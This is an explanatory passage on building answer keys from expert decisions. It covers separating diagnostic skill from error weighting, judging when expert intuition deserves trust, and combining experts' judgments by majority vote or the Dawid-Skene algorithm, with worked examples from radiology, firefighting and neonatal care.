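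Neither A nor B is better in general. A catches 10 more sick patients than B and treats 27 more healthy ones. If a missed case counts as much as w needless treatments, their costs are equal when

10w + 45 = 20w + 18, or w = 2.7.

A is better if the weight is above 2.7, and B is better if it is below. At a weight of two, A's weighted errors add up to 65 and B's to 58. More X-rays can't settle which is right, because the answer depends on how bad each error is.

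C treats more patients than A (197 versus 135) but also misses more sick ones (20 versus 10), so it must treat more healthy patients too. Since C makes more of both errors, it is worse than A however the two are weighted.

C's high treatment rate alone doesn't show excessive caution, because C may value the two errors much as A does. At a weight of seven, treating a patient is worthwhile when the chance of pneumonia p satisfies 7p > 1 − p, which means p above 12.5%. A can put most healthy patients well below 12.5%, but C sees the signs less clearly, so more of them stay above it. Poor skill has led C to a low threshold, which under the bell-curve assumption is close to the best C can choose at that weight.

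### Pneumonia diagnoses in the veterans' hospitals

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu looked for this pattern in the records of US veterans' hospitals. After exclusions, the published analysis covered 4.67 million of the 5.5 million chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015, according to *Missed diagnoses*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the researchers work. The working-paper version lists 3,199 radiologists.

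The hospitals in the study typically send an image to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place at similar times, who reads the image is largely random. Economists call this quasi-random assignment, and it protects the study from differences in case mix.

Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one at a veterans' facility within 10 days. Misses ranged from 0.2% of all patients for radiologists at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th. In relative terms, that spread is much wider than the 8.9% to 12.3% range for diagnoses.

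If the radiologists had been equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients would have missed fewer cases. Each extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss, so a one-point rise in the diagnosis rate should have lowered the miss rate, the share of patients sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia, by between zero and one point. Instead, the miss rate rose by 0.29 points. Like C, the radiologists who diagnosed more tended to make more of both errors.

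Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary by the same researchers, gives a rule for comparing two radiologists who see similar patients. A radiologist is less skilled than the other if her miss rate is higher and her diagnosis rate is equal or higher, or if her diagnosis rate is lower and her miss rate is higher by more than the difference in diagnosis rates. By this rule, C is less skilled than A. The rule can't rank A and B, because B's diagnosis rate is 3.7 points lower and B's miss rate is only one point higher, which a higher threshold could explain. A hospital can apply the rule without knowing which of the treated patients were healthy.

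Chan and colleagues measured skill and weights separately, using the model that gave the average cost ratio of 6.71. In that model, each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition. The correlation between signal and condition averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 at the 90th.

The researchers simulated what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but kept their own weights. The variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. When they gave everyone the same weights and left their skill unchanged, the variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29% and the variation in miss rates did not change significantly. Because the simulations were separate, the percentages need not add up to 100. Different weights affected who got a diagnosis, but the differences in missed pneumonias came mostly from skill.

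### Why forcing equal rates can do harm

A manager who sees C treating 197 patients and A treating 135 might tell C to treat only 135. Under the bell-curve assumption, C would then treat about 70 sick patients and 65 healthy ones, and miss 30 pneumonias instead of 20. If each missed pneumonia counts as much as seven unnecessary treatments, C's weighted error total would rise from 257 to 7 × 30 + 65 = 275. The two experts' treatment rates would match, but C's patients would be worse off because C would be no better at telling who has pneumonia.

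Chan and colleagues found the same effect when they simulated a single threshold for all radiologists. Unnecessary diagnoses fell, but misses rose, and the extra misses did more harm than the avoided diagnoses would have. Setting the best threshold for each level of skill helped only a little, while raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile worked much better.

Common standards can still help in some cases. In the simulations, a uniform threshold worked better than improving skill when society's weights were very different from the radiologists' own. If doctors overtreat because they are paid to, a rule that makes them treat less may well help.

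### What the result depends on

The claim that skill differs depends mainly on how patients were assigned to radiologists. If some radiologists had received sicker patients, they would have diagnosed more cases and missed more even with equal skill. Chan and colleagues checked this with 77 characteristics of patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient had a pneumonia diagnosis but barely predicted which radiologist the patient got. The balance wasn't perfect across all 104 hospital units, so the researchers repeated the analysis in the 44 where they detected no imbalance in patients' ages between radiologists. The slope there was 0.34, slightly larger than in the full sample. It also stayed well above zero under all 1,024 combinations of patient controls they tried.

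A second weakness is that the researchers could see a miss only if the patient came back. Some patients might have gone to another hospital or recovered without help, and others might have developed pneumonia after the X-ray. The main findings held when the researchers looked only at veterans who relied heavily on these hospitals, and when they counted only misses that led to a hospital admission. Their model also allows for pneumonia that appears later.

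The figures of 6.71, 39% and 78% require more assumptions than the finding of unequal skill. The model assumes that the signals follow bell curves and that all radiologists fall on one scale of skill. It also sets aside about a third of the X-rays as having nothing to do with pneumonia. The researchers did not observe unnecessary diagnoses directly but inferred them from an estimate that 5.1% of the remaining patients had pneumonia. Without the model, the data show only that this share is between 1.5% and 7.4%. In the abstract of the published version, Chan and colleagues are suitably careful and describe skill and preferences as "partially identified", where the working paper had "identified".

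"Skill" and "preferences" also include factors that the words don't suggest. A radiologist who writes unclear reports will look less skilled, because the ordering physician helps make the diagnosis. A radiologist who overestimates her own accuracy will set the wrong threshold for her skill, and this error will appear in the model as a preference. If asked, the radiologists might therefore give a ratio other than 6.71.

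### Studies that start from other assumptions

Many researchers who study practice variation have assumed that experts are equally skilled. Currie and colleagues discuss a study by Abaluck and colleagues of US doctors who order CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lung. Abaluck and colleagues used patients' records to predict the risk of a clot, then looked at the lowest-risk patients that each doctor scanned. If all doctors read the signs equally well, a doctor whose borderline patients have a higher risk must have a higher threshold for ordering a scan. This method accounts for differences in case mix, but it relies on the assumption of equal skill to treat any remaining difference as a difference in threshold. An analyst who assumed that A and C were equally skilled would conclude that C should treat fewer patients, with the results described above.

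Abaluck and colleagues also found that doctors on average gave the wrong weight to some of the signs, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the same kind of error in a study of testing for heart attacks. Comparing doctors with each other can't reveal an error they all make, and neither can a noise audit.

Currie and MacLeod measured skill in a different way, using records of births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006. They first estimated each mother's need for a cesarean from her medical conditions, then checked how strongly each doctor's decisions responded to it. The idea is easiest to see with the three experts. Among patients whose chance of pneumonia is ρ, an expert treats

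false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × ρ.

For A this is 0.05 + 0.85ρ, and for C it is 0.13 + 0.67ρ. C treats more of the patients who probably don't need treatment and fewer of those who probably do. Currie and MacLeod found this pattern in the birth records, where a one-standard-deviation increase in diagnostic skill went with 15.5% fewer cesareans among the lower-risk half of mothers and 5.5% more among the higher-risk half. Bad health outcomes fell in both groups, by 15.3% and 9.1% respectively. They warn that cutting cesareans across the board would deny the operation to some women who need it.

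The method allows doctors to differ in both skill and threshold. Currie and colleagues point out that the slope depends on a doctor's beliefs about when surgery is warranted as well as on skill. A and B are about equally skilled, but A's slope is 0.85 and B's is 0.78. Treating the slope as a measure of skill therefore means assuming that the doctors have similar thresholds.

An answer key built this way can also contain mistakes that most experts make. Currie and MacLeod estimated need from what New Jersey doctors usually did. If most of them misjudged a certain kind of patient, the estimate would be wrong in the same way, and a doctor who got those patients right would look less skilled.

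### Six examiners and 149 lumps

Separating skill from threshold takes far fewer assumptions when experts read the same cases and a laboratory test later establishes the correct answer. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (Pillong, Walzer and colleagues, 2026), six examiners judged ultrasound images of 149 lumps in the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear. Tissue examination had shown that 47 were malignant. All six received the same images and clinical facts, so neither case mix nor missing information can explain the differences between them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

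| Examiner | Malignant lumps found | Benign lumps called malignant | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 of 47 | 15 of 102 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 32 of 47 | 13 of 102 | 1.61 |
| 3 | 40 of 47 | 7 of 101 | 2.52 |
| 4 | 35 of 47 | 21 of 102 | 1.48 |
| 5 | 34 of 47 | 36 of 102 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 34 of 47 | 41 of 101 | 0.83 |

Examiner 6 called 75 lumps malignant and Examiner 1 called 49, but each found 34 of the malignant ones, so Examiner 6's 26 extra calls were all false alarms. Examiners 1 and 2 look more like A and B, with almost equal skill and slightly different thresholds, but a difference of two or three lumps could easily be chance. Examiner 3 found the most malignant lumps with the fewest false alarms, and so did better than the other five however you weight misses against false alarms.

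The examiners agreed unanimously on 61 lumps but were wrong about four of them, calling one malignant lump benign and three benign lumps malignant. These four had features that usually indicate the diagnosis the examiners gave. The study is small and covers only lumps that doctors had found worrying enough to biopsy or remove. The examiners also worked from stored images and couldn't move the probe for a better view. Pillong and colleagues caution that the threshold estimates are too uncertain to count as lasting traits of the examiners. The differences in skill are clearer, at least between Examiner 3 and the two weakest examiners.

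### What each cause means for an answer key

| Cause of disagreement | Evidence that points to it | What to do with the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Different needs | The gap closes when one compares similar cases | Add the facts that separate the cases, and give each its own answer |
| Different wishes | Patients who understand their options choose differently | State the patient's wish in the case, or accept every option a patient could reasonably choose |
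| Different information | Experts agree once they see the same file | Have experts judge the case again from the file the agent will see |
| Different weights on errors | Experts are on the same ROC curve at different points | Have the organization choose the weights, then work out the answer from them |
| Different skill | One expert makes more of both errors | Use outcomes or better readers, and don't accept the weaker expert's errors as alternatives |
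| Habit or resources | Rates follow the region, the training or the number of beds | Check each option against evidence of benefit, and accept several only if they work equally well |

A tester who mistakes a difference in skill for a difference of opinion will count plain errors as acceptable answers. Treating patients' different wishes as noise and taking a majority vote will lead the tester to mark an agent wrong for giving a patient what she asked for.

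The best threshold depends on the skill of whoever uses it. Suppose an agent can read X-rays as well as A but has learned from C to treat 13% of healthy patients. Under the bell-curve assumption, it would catch about 96 of the 100 sick patients and treat 117 healthy ones. Counting each missed case as seven unnecessary treatments, its weighted error total is 7 × 4 + 117 = 145, compared with 115 for A. C's threshold made sense for C, but the agent reads X-rays more accurately and should treat fewer people. The hospital should therefore decide how bad each kind of error is and use that, along with the agent's own accuracy, to set the agent's threshold.

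## Judging whose expertise deserves weight

Tissue tests showed which of the six ultrasound examiners read parotid lumps best. Most decisions in a log have no such test, so whoever writes an answer key needs other grounds for trusting one expert over another. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about this. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professionals' intuitions go wrong, while Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that each was right about a different kind of work.

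### How experienced people decide

Klein's field, naturalistic decision making, is the study of how experienced people decide in real working conditions, often with little time and incomplete information. It grew out of research on chess, in which Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones. The field took shape after 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake and the US Navy began a research program on decisions under stress. The next year, 30 researchers who studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others met to look for what their findings had in common.

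Klein had already studied firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 decision points, where at least two courses of action were open. At 127 of them, the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and took the action that went with it. Officers weighed options against each other at fewer than 12% of the points. They rarely felt they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

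Klein and colleagues called this process recognition-primed decision making. The expert first recognizes what kind of situation it is, which brings to mind what to aim for, what to watch, what to expect next and what one normally does. The expert then imagines carrying out the most typical action, adopts it if it works in imagination, and otherwise amends it or moves on to the next most typical one.

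One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the metal supports of a highway sign. He first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on, saw that this would endanger her and his crew, and rejected it. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then looked for another way to attach it but found none simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens from behind with one buckle. This took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

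### What a logged action shows

The commander used a ladder belt to rescue the woman, but it was made for firefighters in heavy coats and was too big for her. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realized afterward that he could simply have tied a rope to her wrists. A log of the incident might read "ladder belt used, victim rescued". Anyone who used that entry as an answer key would mark an agent wrong for choosing the rope.

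The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. If experts satisfice, a logged action is some evidence that the action was acceptable, but not that the alternatives were worse. A physician who prescribes one antibiotic may never have considered another that would have worked just as well. The second drug's absence from the log is no reason for a tester to exclude it from the acceptable set.

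Sometimes the option that the expert didn't consider is worse. In a house fire, one commander sent a hose crew in through the building. He didn't think of sending them around the back, which might have been faster, until the interviewers asked about it. He rejected the idea at once, explaining that spraying water from behind would have driven the fire further into the house.

The fireground study is a limited guide to other work. The officers described their thinking from memory, and the researchers did not formally check whether two people would code an interview the same way. Most of the decisions also took less than a minute. In an oil pumping station fire that lasted about a week, officers deliberated between options at 8 of 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 in the other incidents. A physician who spends an hour on a treatment plan may well have compared several options. But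 Kahneman and Klein report that researchers have found the recognition-primed pattern in slower work too, including system design, so a tester shouldn't assume that someone compared options just because they had time to.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

People can recognize patterns that aren't there. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. First, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next or to how an action will turn out. Second, the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The cues don't have to make the outcome certain. Poker meets the first condition because some bets are reliably better than others, even though a good bet often loses.

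Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions when they judge whether a baby is developing an infection. Infections have early signs, an experienced nurse has seen many sick babies, and a blood test or the baby's condition soon shows whether she was right. People who predict share prices fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Traders can't learn cues that don't exist, even in twenty years of practice, so the answers in a key built from veteran traders' picks would be right mostly by luck.

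Emergency medicine falls somewhere between the two. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, point out that emergency physicians see the immediate result of a treatment but often not the later ones, and that the patients who come back are a biased sample. Sartori, Watsjold and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation*, interviewed 11 emergency physicians at a children's hospital about how they treat asthma attacks. One said that the patients who returned all seemed to be those she had not given steroids, so she had started prescribing steroids more readily. She may be right, but she can't tell from the returning patients alone, because she rarely hears about the children who recovered at home without steroids.

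The radiologists in the pneumonia example have the same problem. X-rays contain valid cues, but a radiologist who reports pneumonia in a healthy patient will probably never learn of the mistake, since the patient takes antibiotics and stays well. A radiologist who misses a case might hear about it if the patient returns to the same hospital. After years under these conditions, a radiologist could learn to avoid misses but learn little about false alarms.

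### Why confidence is a poor guide

Experts' confidence is an unreliable guide to their accuracy, though asking about it is much easier than studying their working conditions. When people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70% of the time, according to Larrick and Feiler. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would do. The training school's figures showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he remained just as confident in each new case.

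Kahneman and Klein explain that people can't tell from an intuition itself where it came from. A judgment based on thousands of similar cases comes to mind in the same way as one based on a superficial resemblance. Confidence depends largely on whether the evidence is consistent, and weak, repetitive evidence is very consistent. For example, three notes in a patient's file that all copy the same mistaken diagnosis might make a physician more confident than one note would.

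In some fields, experts' stated confidence helps predict whether they are right. When American weather forecasters, who find out each day whether it rained, gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time. Pathologists reading breast biopsies also agreed with an expert panel more often on the slides they found easier. A hospital can therefore give weight to stated confidence if it first checks, on cases with known answers, how often each expert is right when they say they are 90% sure.

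### Expertise in one task but not another

The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of many occupations and grouped them by how well experienced people performed. He listed livestock judges, test pilots and astronomers among the good performers, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor ones. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some parts of their job and not at others.

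Professionals may be skilled at some parts of their job but not others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar split among financial analysts, who can estimate what a company's shares are worth from its earnings but can't reliably predict how the price will change. The analyst uses the same files and vocabulary for both tasks, so neither the analyst nor a client will easily notice where the skill ends.

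An organization should therefore decide whom to trust task by task. The hospital's agent might read an X-ray, order a further test and choose a drug. The radiologist who is best at reading X-rays may have no particular skill at choosing drugs.

### Credentials, reputation and track record

Credentials are the easiest way to identify experts, but they mostly show that someone has completed training. Larrick and Feiler cite early studies in which practicing clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students. Philip Tetlock, who followed political experts' forecasts for years, found that their long-term predictions were no more accurate than those of newspaper readers. Credentials are more useful for ruling people out, since somebody with no medical training is unlikely to read X-rays well.

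Most researchers in naturalistic decision making identify experts by asking colleagues to name the best people. This works reasonably well when colleagues can see the results. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread as far if a certain captain had been there. The method is weaker when colleagues see only how someone talks. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently about the stars without getting any predictions right.

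A track record is better evidence, if it is long enough. If 100 people toss a coin each year to predict whether the stock market will rise, about three will be right five years in a row. The cases also need to be comparable, because a surgeon who takes only easy patients will have good results. And the expert must not be able to cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease he predicted.

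If experts have judged enough of the same cases, an analyst can use their track records to calculate a statistical weight for each expert. But a track record requires known outcomes, and an organization that had them for every decision could judge the agent directly against those outcomes.

### Scoring experts without knowing the answers

Weiss and Shanteau proposed a measure for work in which nobody knows the right answers, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They reasoned that an expert must respond differently to cases that differ (discrimination) and similarly to cases that are alike (consistency). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index combines the two:

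CWS = discrimination between cases / inconsistency on repeated cases.

A higher score is better. To calculate it, a tester needs each expert to judge several cases at least twice. A noise audit with repeat readings already collects these judgments.

Suppose radiologists J, K and L each rate the chance of pneumonia in four patients' X-rays. They rate each X-ray twice, without knowing that any are repeats. Patients 1 and 2 are healthy, and patients 3 and 4 have pneumonia.

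| | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 (healthy) | 10, 20 | 84, 86 | 40, 60 |
| Patient 2 (healthy) | 20, 30 | 74, 76 | 55, 35 |
| Patient 3 (pneumonia) | 70, 80 | 24, 26 | 45, 65 |
| Patient 4 (pneumonia) | 80, 90 | 14, 16 | 60, 40 |
| Discrimination | 2,467 | 2,467 | 33 |
| Inconsistency | 50 | 2 | 200 |
| CWS | 49 | 1,233 | 0.17 |

J's average ratings for the four patients are 15, 25, 75 and 85, and the overall average is 50. The squared distances from 50 add up to 3,700. Multiplying this by two (the number of readings per X-ray) and dividing by three (one less than the number of patients) gives a discrimination of 2,467. Inconsistency is half the squared difference between the two readings of each X-ray, averaged over the patients. J's readings always differ by 10, so J's inconsistency is 10² / 2 = 50, and the index is 2,467 / 50 = 49.

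L gets a very low score and deserves it, because L's ratings differ more between two readings of the same X-ray than between patients. But K gets the highest score by far despite being wrong about every patient. Perhaps K mistakes a harmless scar for pneumonia, and in this sample only the healthy patients have scars. K separates the patients exactly as widely as J does and repeats each rating almost perfectly. The formula squares the differences, so putting the patients in the wrong order doesn't lower K's score.

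A low score is therefore a good reason to doubt an expert, but a high score isn't enough reason to trust one. The evidence from real experts is mixed. *Empirical assessment of expertise* reports two studies in which the index separated experts from nonexperts. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, and pilots with more flying experience did not score higher. Without known answers, one can't tell whether the index missed the pilots' skill or flying had not made them better at this task.

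### Cues that never reach the log

An expert who deserves trust may still have acted on something nobody wrote down. In one of the fireground incidents, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water. A log of the evacuation would probably not mention how quiet the house was.

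Some cues also make sense only over time. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns. All the early signs are likely to appear at some point in a baby's stay, whether or not the baby has the disease. Experienced nurses track small changes and look for clusters of them. If a log records only the baby's readings at the moment the nurse called a doctor, her decision may look arbitrary, and an agent trained on that log could attribute it to the wrong sign.

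Writing down more cues doesn't fully solve the problem. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from an accurate written list of the signs in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even when they saw the photograph afterward. So when a tester asks experts to rejudge logged cases from written notes, the format may cause some of the experts' errors.

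### Interviews about critical decisions

Experts often can't say what they noticed when asked directly. The critical decision method, which grew out of the fireground interviews, addresses this by focusing on one real incident. The officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back to each decision point, asking what the officer had seen, what else might have been possible and what a novice might have done. An interview took about two hours, and analyzing one incident took another three to seven.

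Kahneman and Klein describe how Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method to interview neonatal nurses who could detect infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it, but the interviews produced a list of cues. Some had not appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training program.

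### Comparing reasons with ShadowBox

An organization can also collect reasons from several experts on the same case. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised a training exercise, now called ShadowBox, that does this. A trainee reads a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one, the trainee ranks a few options, such as actions to take or cues to watch, and explains why. The trainee then sees how a panel of experts ranked the same options and their reasons. If the experts disagree and discussion doesn't settle it, the trainee sees the minority view too.

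Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested the exercise on US Marines with scenarios about dealing with civilians. Among Marines who saw the panel's answers, the share of top choices that matched the panel's rose from 46% in the first scenario to 59% in the fourth, a relative gain of 28%. A group that did the same scenarios without seeing the panel's answers matched the panel's top choices 44% of the time in the fourth scenario. In a second test, soldiers who used tablets improved by 21%, but that test had no comparison group.

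These figures measure agreement with the panel, and Klein and Borders, who both worked for the company that develops ShadowBox, say it is uncertain how agreement translates into job performance. The choice of panel matters even more. The researchers started with eight experts and excluded five because their answers did not fit the training's intended approach, which was to win civilians' trust. The five had extensive combat experience but little experience cooperating with civilians, so this may be a fair case of fractionated expertise. However, choosing experts by their answers guarantees that the panel will support the approach. An organization that wants its agent to put civilians' trust first should present that as its own decision, not as what experts think.

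For an answer key, the experts' written reasons are more useful than their rankings. If two experts rank the options differently because one overlooked a threat, that expert may change their mind on hearing about it. If both noticed the threat but one was more willing to accept the risk, the organization has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Do comparisons punish good judgment?

Sartori and colleagues argue that comparing physicians' admission rates can do harm because the data leave out much of what physicians respond to. At the hospital they studied, physicians differed widely in how often they admitted children with asthma attacks, even after adjustment for severity. In interviews, they said they considered how confident the parents were, how far they trusted a trainee's assessment, how crowded the hospital was and what time of night it was. Sartori and colleagues see this as adaptive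 expertise, the ability to adjust to unusual situations as well as handle routine ones efficiently, and say it should produce variation.

The researchers then showed the physicians a chart of the group's admission rates, without names. Although the physicians had just given good reasons to differ, many wanted to be near the average. One said she wanted to be "perfectly average" on measures such as how many patients came back. If experts change their decisions to be closer to the average, their log will show more agreement, but neither their decisions nor an answer key based on the log will be any better.

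The main objection is that the reasons people give after a decision may be rationalizations. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect people to explain their own decisions accurately, and Sartori and colleagues had no patient outcomes to check the explanations against. Some of the reasons also had little to do with the child. One physician said that near the end of a shift she might reassess and discharge a child early. Unlike parents' confidence, the end of a shift is hard to defend as a reason for discharge.

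The explanations also fit differences between cases better than differences between physicians. Every physician sees anxious parents and works crowded nights, so unless some do so much more often than others, these can't explain why one physician admits more children than a colleague over a whole year. A lasting gap is more likely to come from skill, a different admission threshold, or differences between patients that the severity adjustment missed.

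The interviews are still a useful source of hypotheses, which is how Klein and colleagues treated the firefighters' accounts of their own thinking. The hospital could start recording how confident the parents seem, then check whether children who go home with confident parents do better than equally ill children with hesitant ones.

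## Combining expert judgments into an answer key

Once an organization has decided which experts to trust, it still has to combine their judgments of each case into one entry in the answer key. The easiest way is to count votes. Fitting a statistical model takes more data, having the experts discuss the case takes more of their time, and correcting the key as people find errors is ongoing work. Most of these methods depend on the experts making different mistakes.

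### Majority vote

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, and a very large group is almost certain to be. Errors are independent when knowing that one expert missed a sick patient doesn't help you predict whether another missed her too. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

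Suppose this holds for A, B and C, the invented experts who each judged the same 1,000 patients. A misses 10% of the sick patients, and B and C each miss 20%. The majority misses a patient when at least two of them do, which has a probability of

(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2) + (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.072,

or 7.2 of the 100 sick patients. The same sum with false-alarm rates of 5%, 2% and 13% gives just under 1%, or 8.9 of the 900 healthy patients. If a missed case counts as much as seven needless treatments, the majority's cost is 7 × 7.2 + 8.9, or about 59. A's cost is 115, so the vote does much better than the best expert even though the other two voters are worse than A.

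Condorcet's condition has to hold for each kind of case, not just on average. If each radiologist spots a faint type of pneumonia only 40% of the time, a majority of three will spot it 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. A bigger panel would then improve most of the answer key but make it worse on the faint cases.

Independence is harder to secure because some X-rays mislead everyone. Suppose the same 10 sick patients look healthy to all three experts. A misses only these 10, while B and C each also miss 10 of the other 90 sick patients. If those additional misses are independent, B and C will both miss about 1.1 of the 90 (90 × 1/9 × 1/9). The majority therefore misses about 11.1 patients, more than A would alone. Its total cost is about 87, still below A's, because the vote removes most of the false alarms.

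Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges make the same mistake:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For sick patients, A and B both fail with a probability of 0.02 + 0.12ρ. With independent errors ρ is zero, and both miss the same 2% of the sick patients. With the 10 misleading X-rays ρ is 0.67, and both miss the same 10%.

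Choosing experts with different backgrounds may lower ρ without doing much to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar approach on 15 AI models that judged whether claims were true. With one way of reading the models' judgments, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading them, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much. People may differ from AI models here, but the formula is the same for both, so a hospital shouldn't accept a much less accurate radiologist just because she trained elsewhere.

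A hospital can get the same result as a three-way vote with fewer readings. B and C read every X-ray, and A reads only the ones they disagree on. For yes-or-no questions, A's answer always creates a majority. In the example with independent errors, B and C would disagree on about 162 of the 1,000 patients, so A would have about 838 fewer X-rays to read. A's reading stays independent only if A doesn't see the first two reports.

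### Estimating each expert's errors

Majority vote counts C's opinion as much as A's, although C raises far more false alarms. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data, in which five anesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

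The model gives each expert an error table, which lists how likely the expert is to give each answer for each possible true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the table consists of a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, usually the majority vote. It estimates the error tables from those answers, uses the tables to update the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

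The three experts show how this works. The hospital now knows only who flagged which patients, not who was sick. If the experts' errors are independent, the counts will look roughly like this:

| Who flagged the patient | Patients | Chance of pneumonia after one update |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 58 | 99.9% |
| A and B | 15 | 94% |
| A and C | 20 | 75% |
| B and C | 9 | 77% |
| Only A | 42 | 7% |
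| Only B | 16 | 7% |
| Only C | 111 | 1% |
| Nobody | 729 | Under 0.1% |

The majority vote classifies 102 patients as sick (58 + 15 + 20 + 9) and 898 as healthy. A flagged 93 of the 102 sick patients and 42 of the 898 healthy ones, so the first estimates of A's hit rate and false-alarm rate are 91.2% and 4.7%. The same calculation gives a hit rate of 80.4% and a false-alarm rate of 1.8% for B, and 85.3% and 12.4% for C.

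Now take a patient whom only A and C flagged. The probability that a patient is sick and gets these three answers is

0.102 × 0.912 × (1 − 0.804) × 0.853 = 0.0156,

and the probability that a patient is healthy and gets them is

0.898 × 0.047 × (1 − 0.018) × 0.124 = 0.0051.

Her chance of pneumonia is therefore 0.0156 / (0.0156 + 0.0051), or 75%. The algorithm counts the 20 patients like her as 15 sick and 5 healthy, does the same for the other rows, and recalculates the error tables. The hit rates come to 90% for A, 80% for B and 81% for C. After further rounds, they settle at 89%, 80% and 80%. The true figures are 90%, 80% and 80%, so the algorithm has nearly recovered them from the pattern of votes.

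A probability is more useful than a vote because the hospital can decide how to weigh missed cases against needless treatments. If a missed case counts as much as seven needless treatments, treatment is worthwhile above a 12.5% chance of pneumonia, so one expert's flag isn't enough and the key matches the majority vote. If it counts as much as 15, the cutoff falls to 6.25%, and the key should list treatment as correct for patients flagged only by A or only by B, but not for those flagged only by C.

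How much the Dawid-Skene model improves on majority vote depends on the experts. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who missed true cases more often than they raised false alarms. With three ratings per item, majority vote recovered 79.4% of the right answers and the model recovered 88.1%. Two of the 12 simulated raters were worse than chance. In a separate simulation without such raters, the model's lead over majority vote was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

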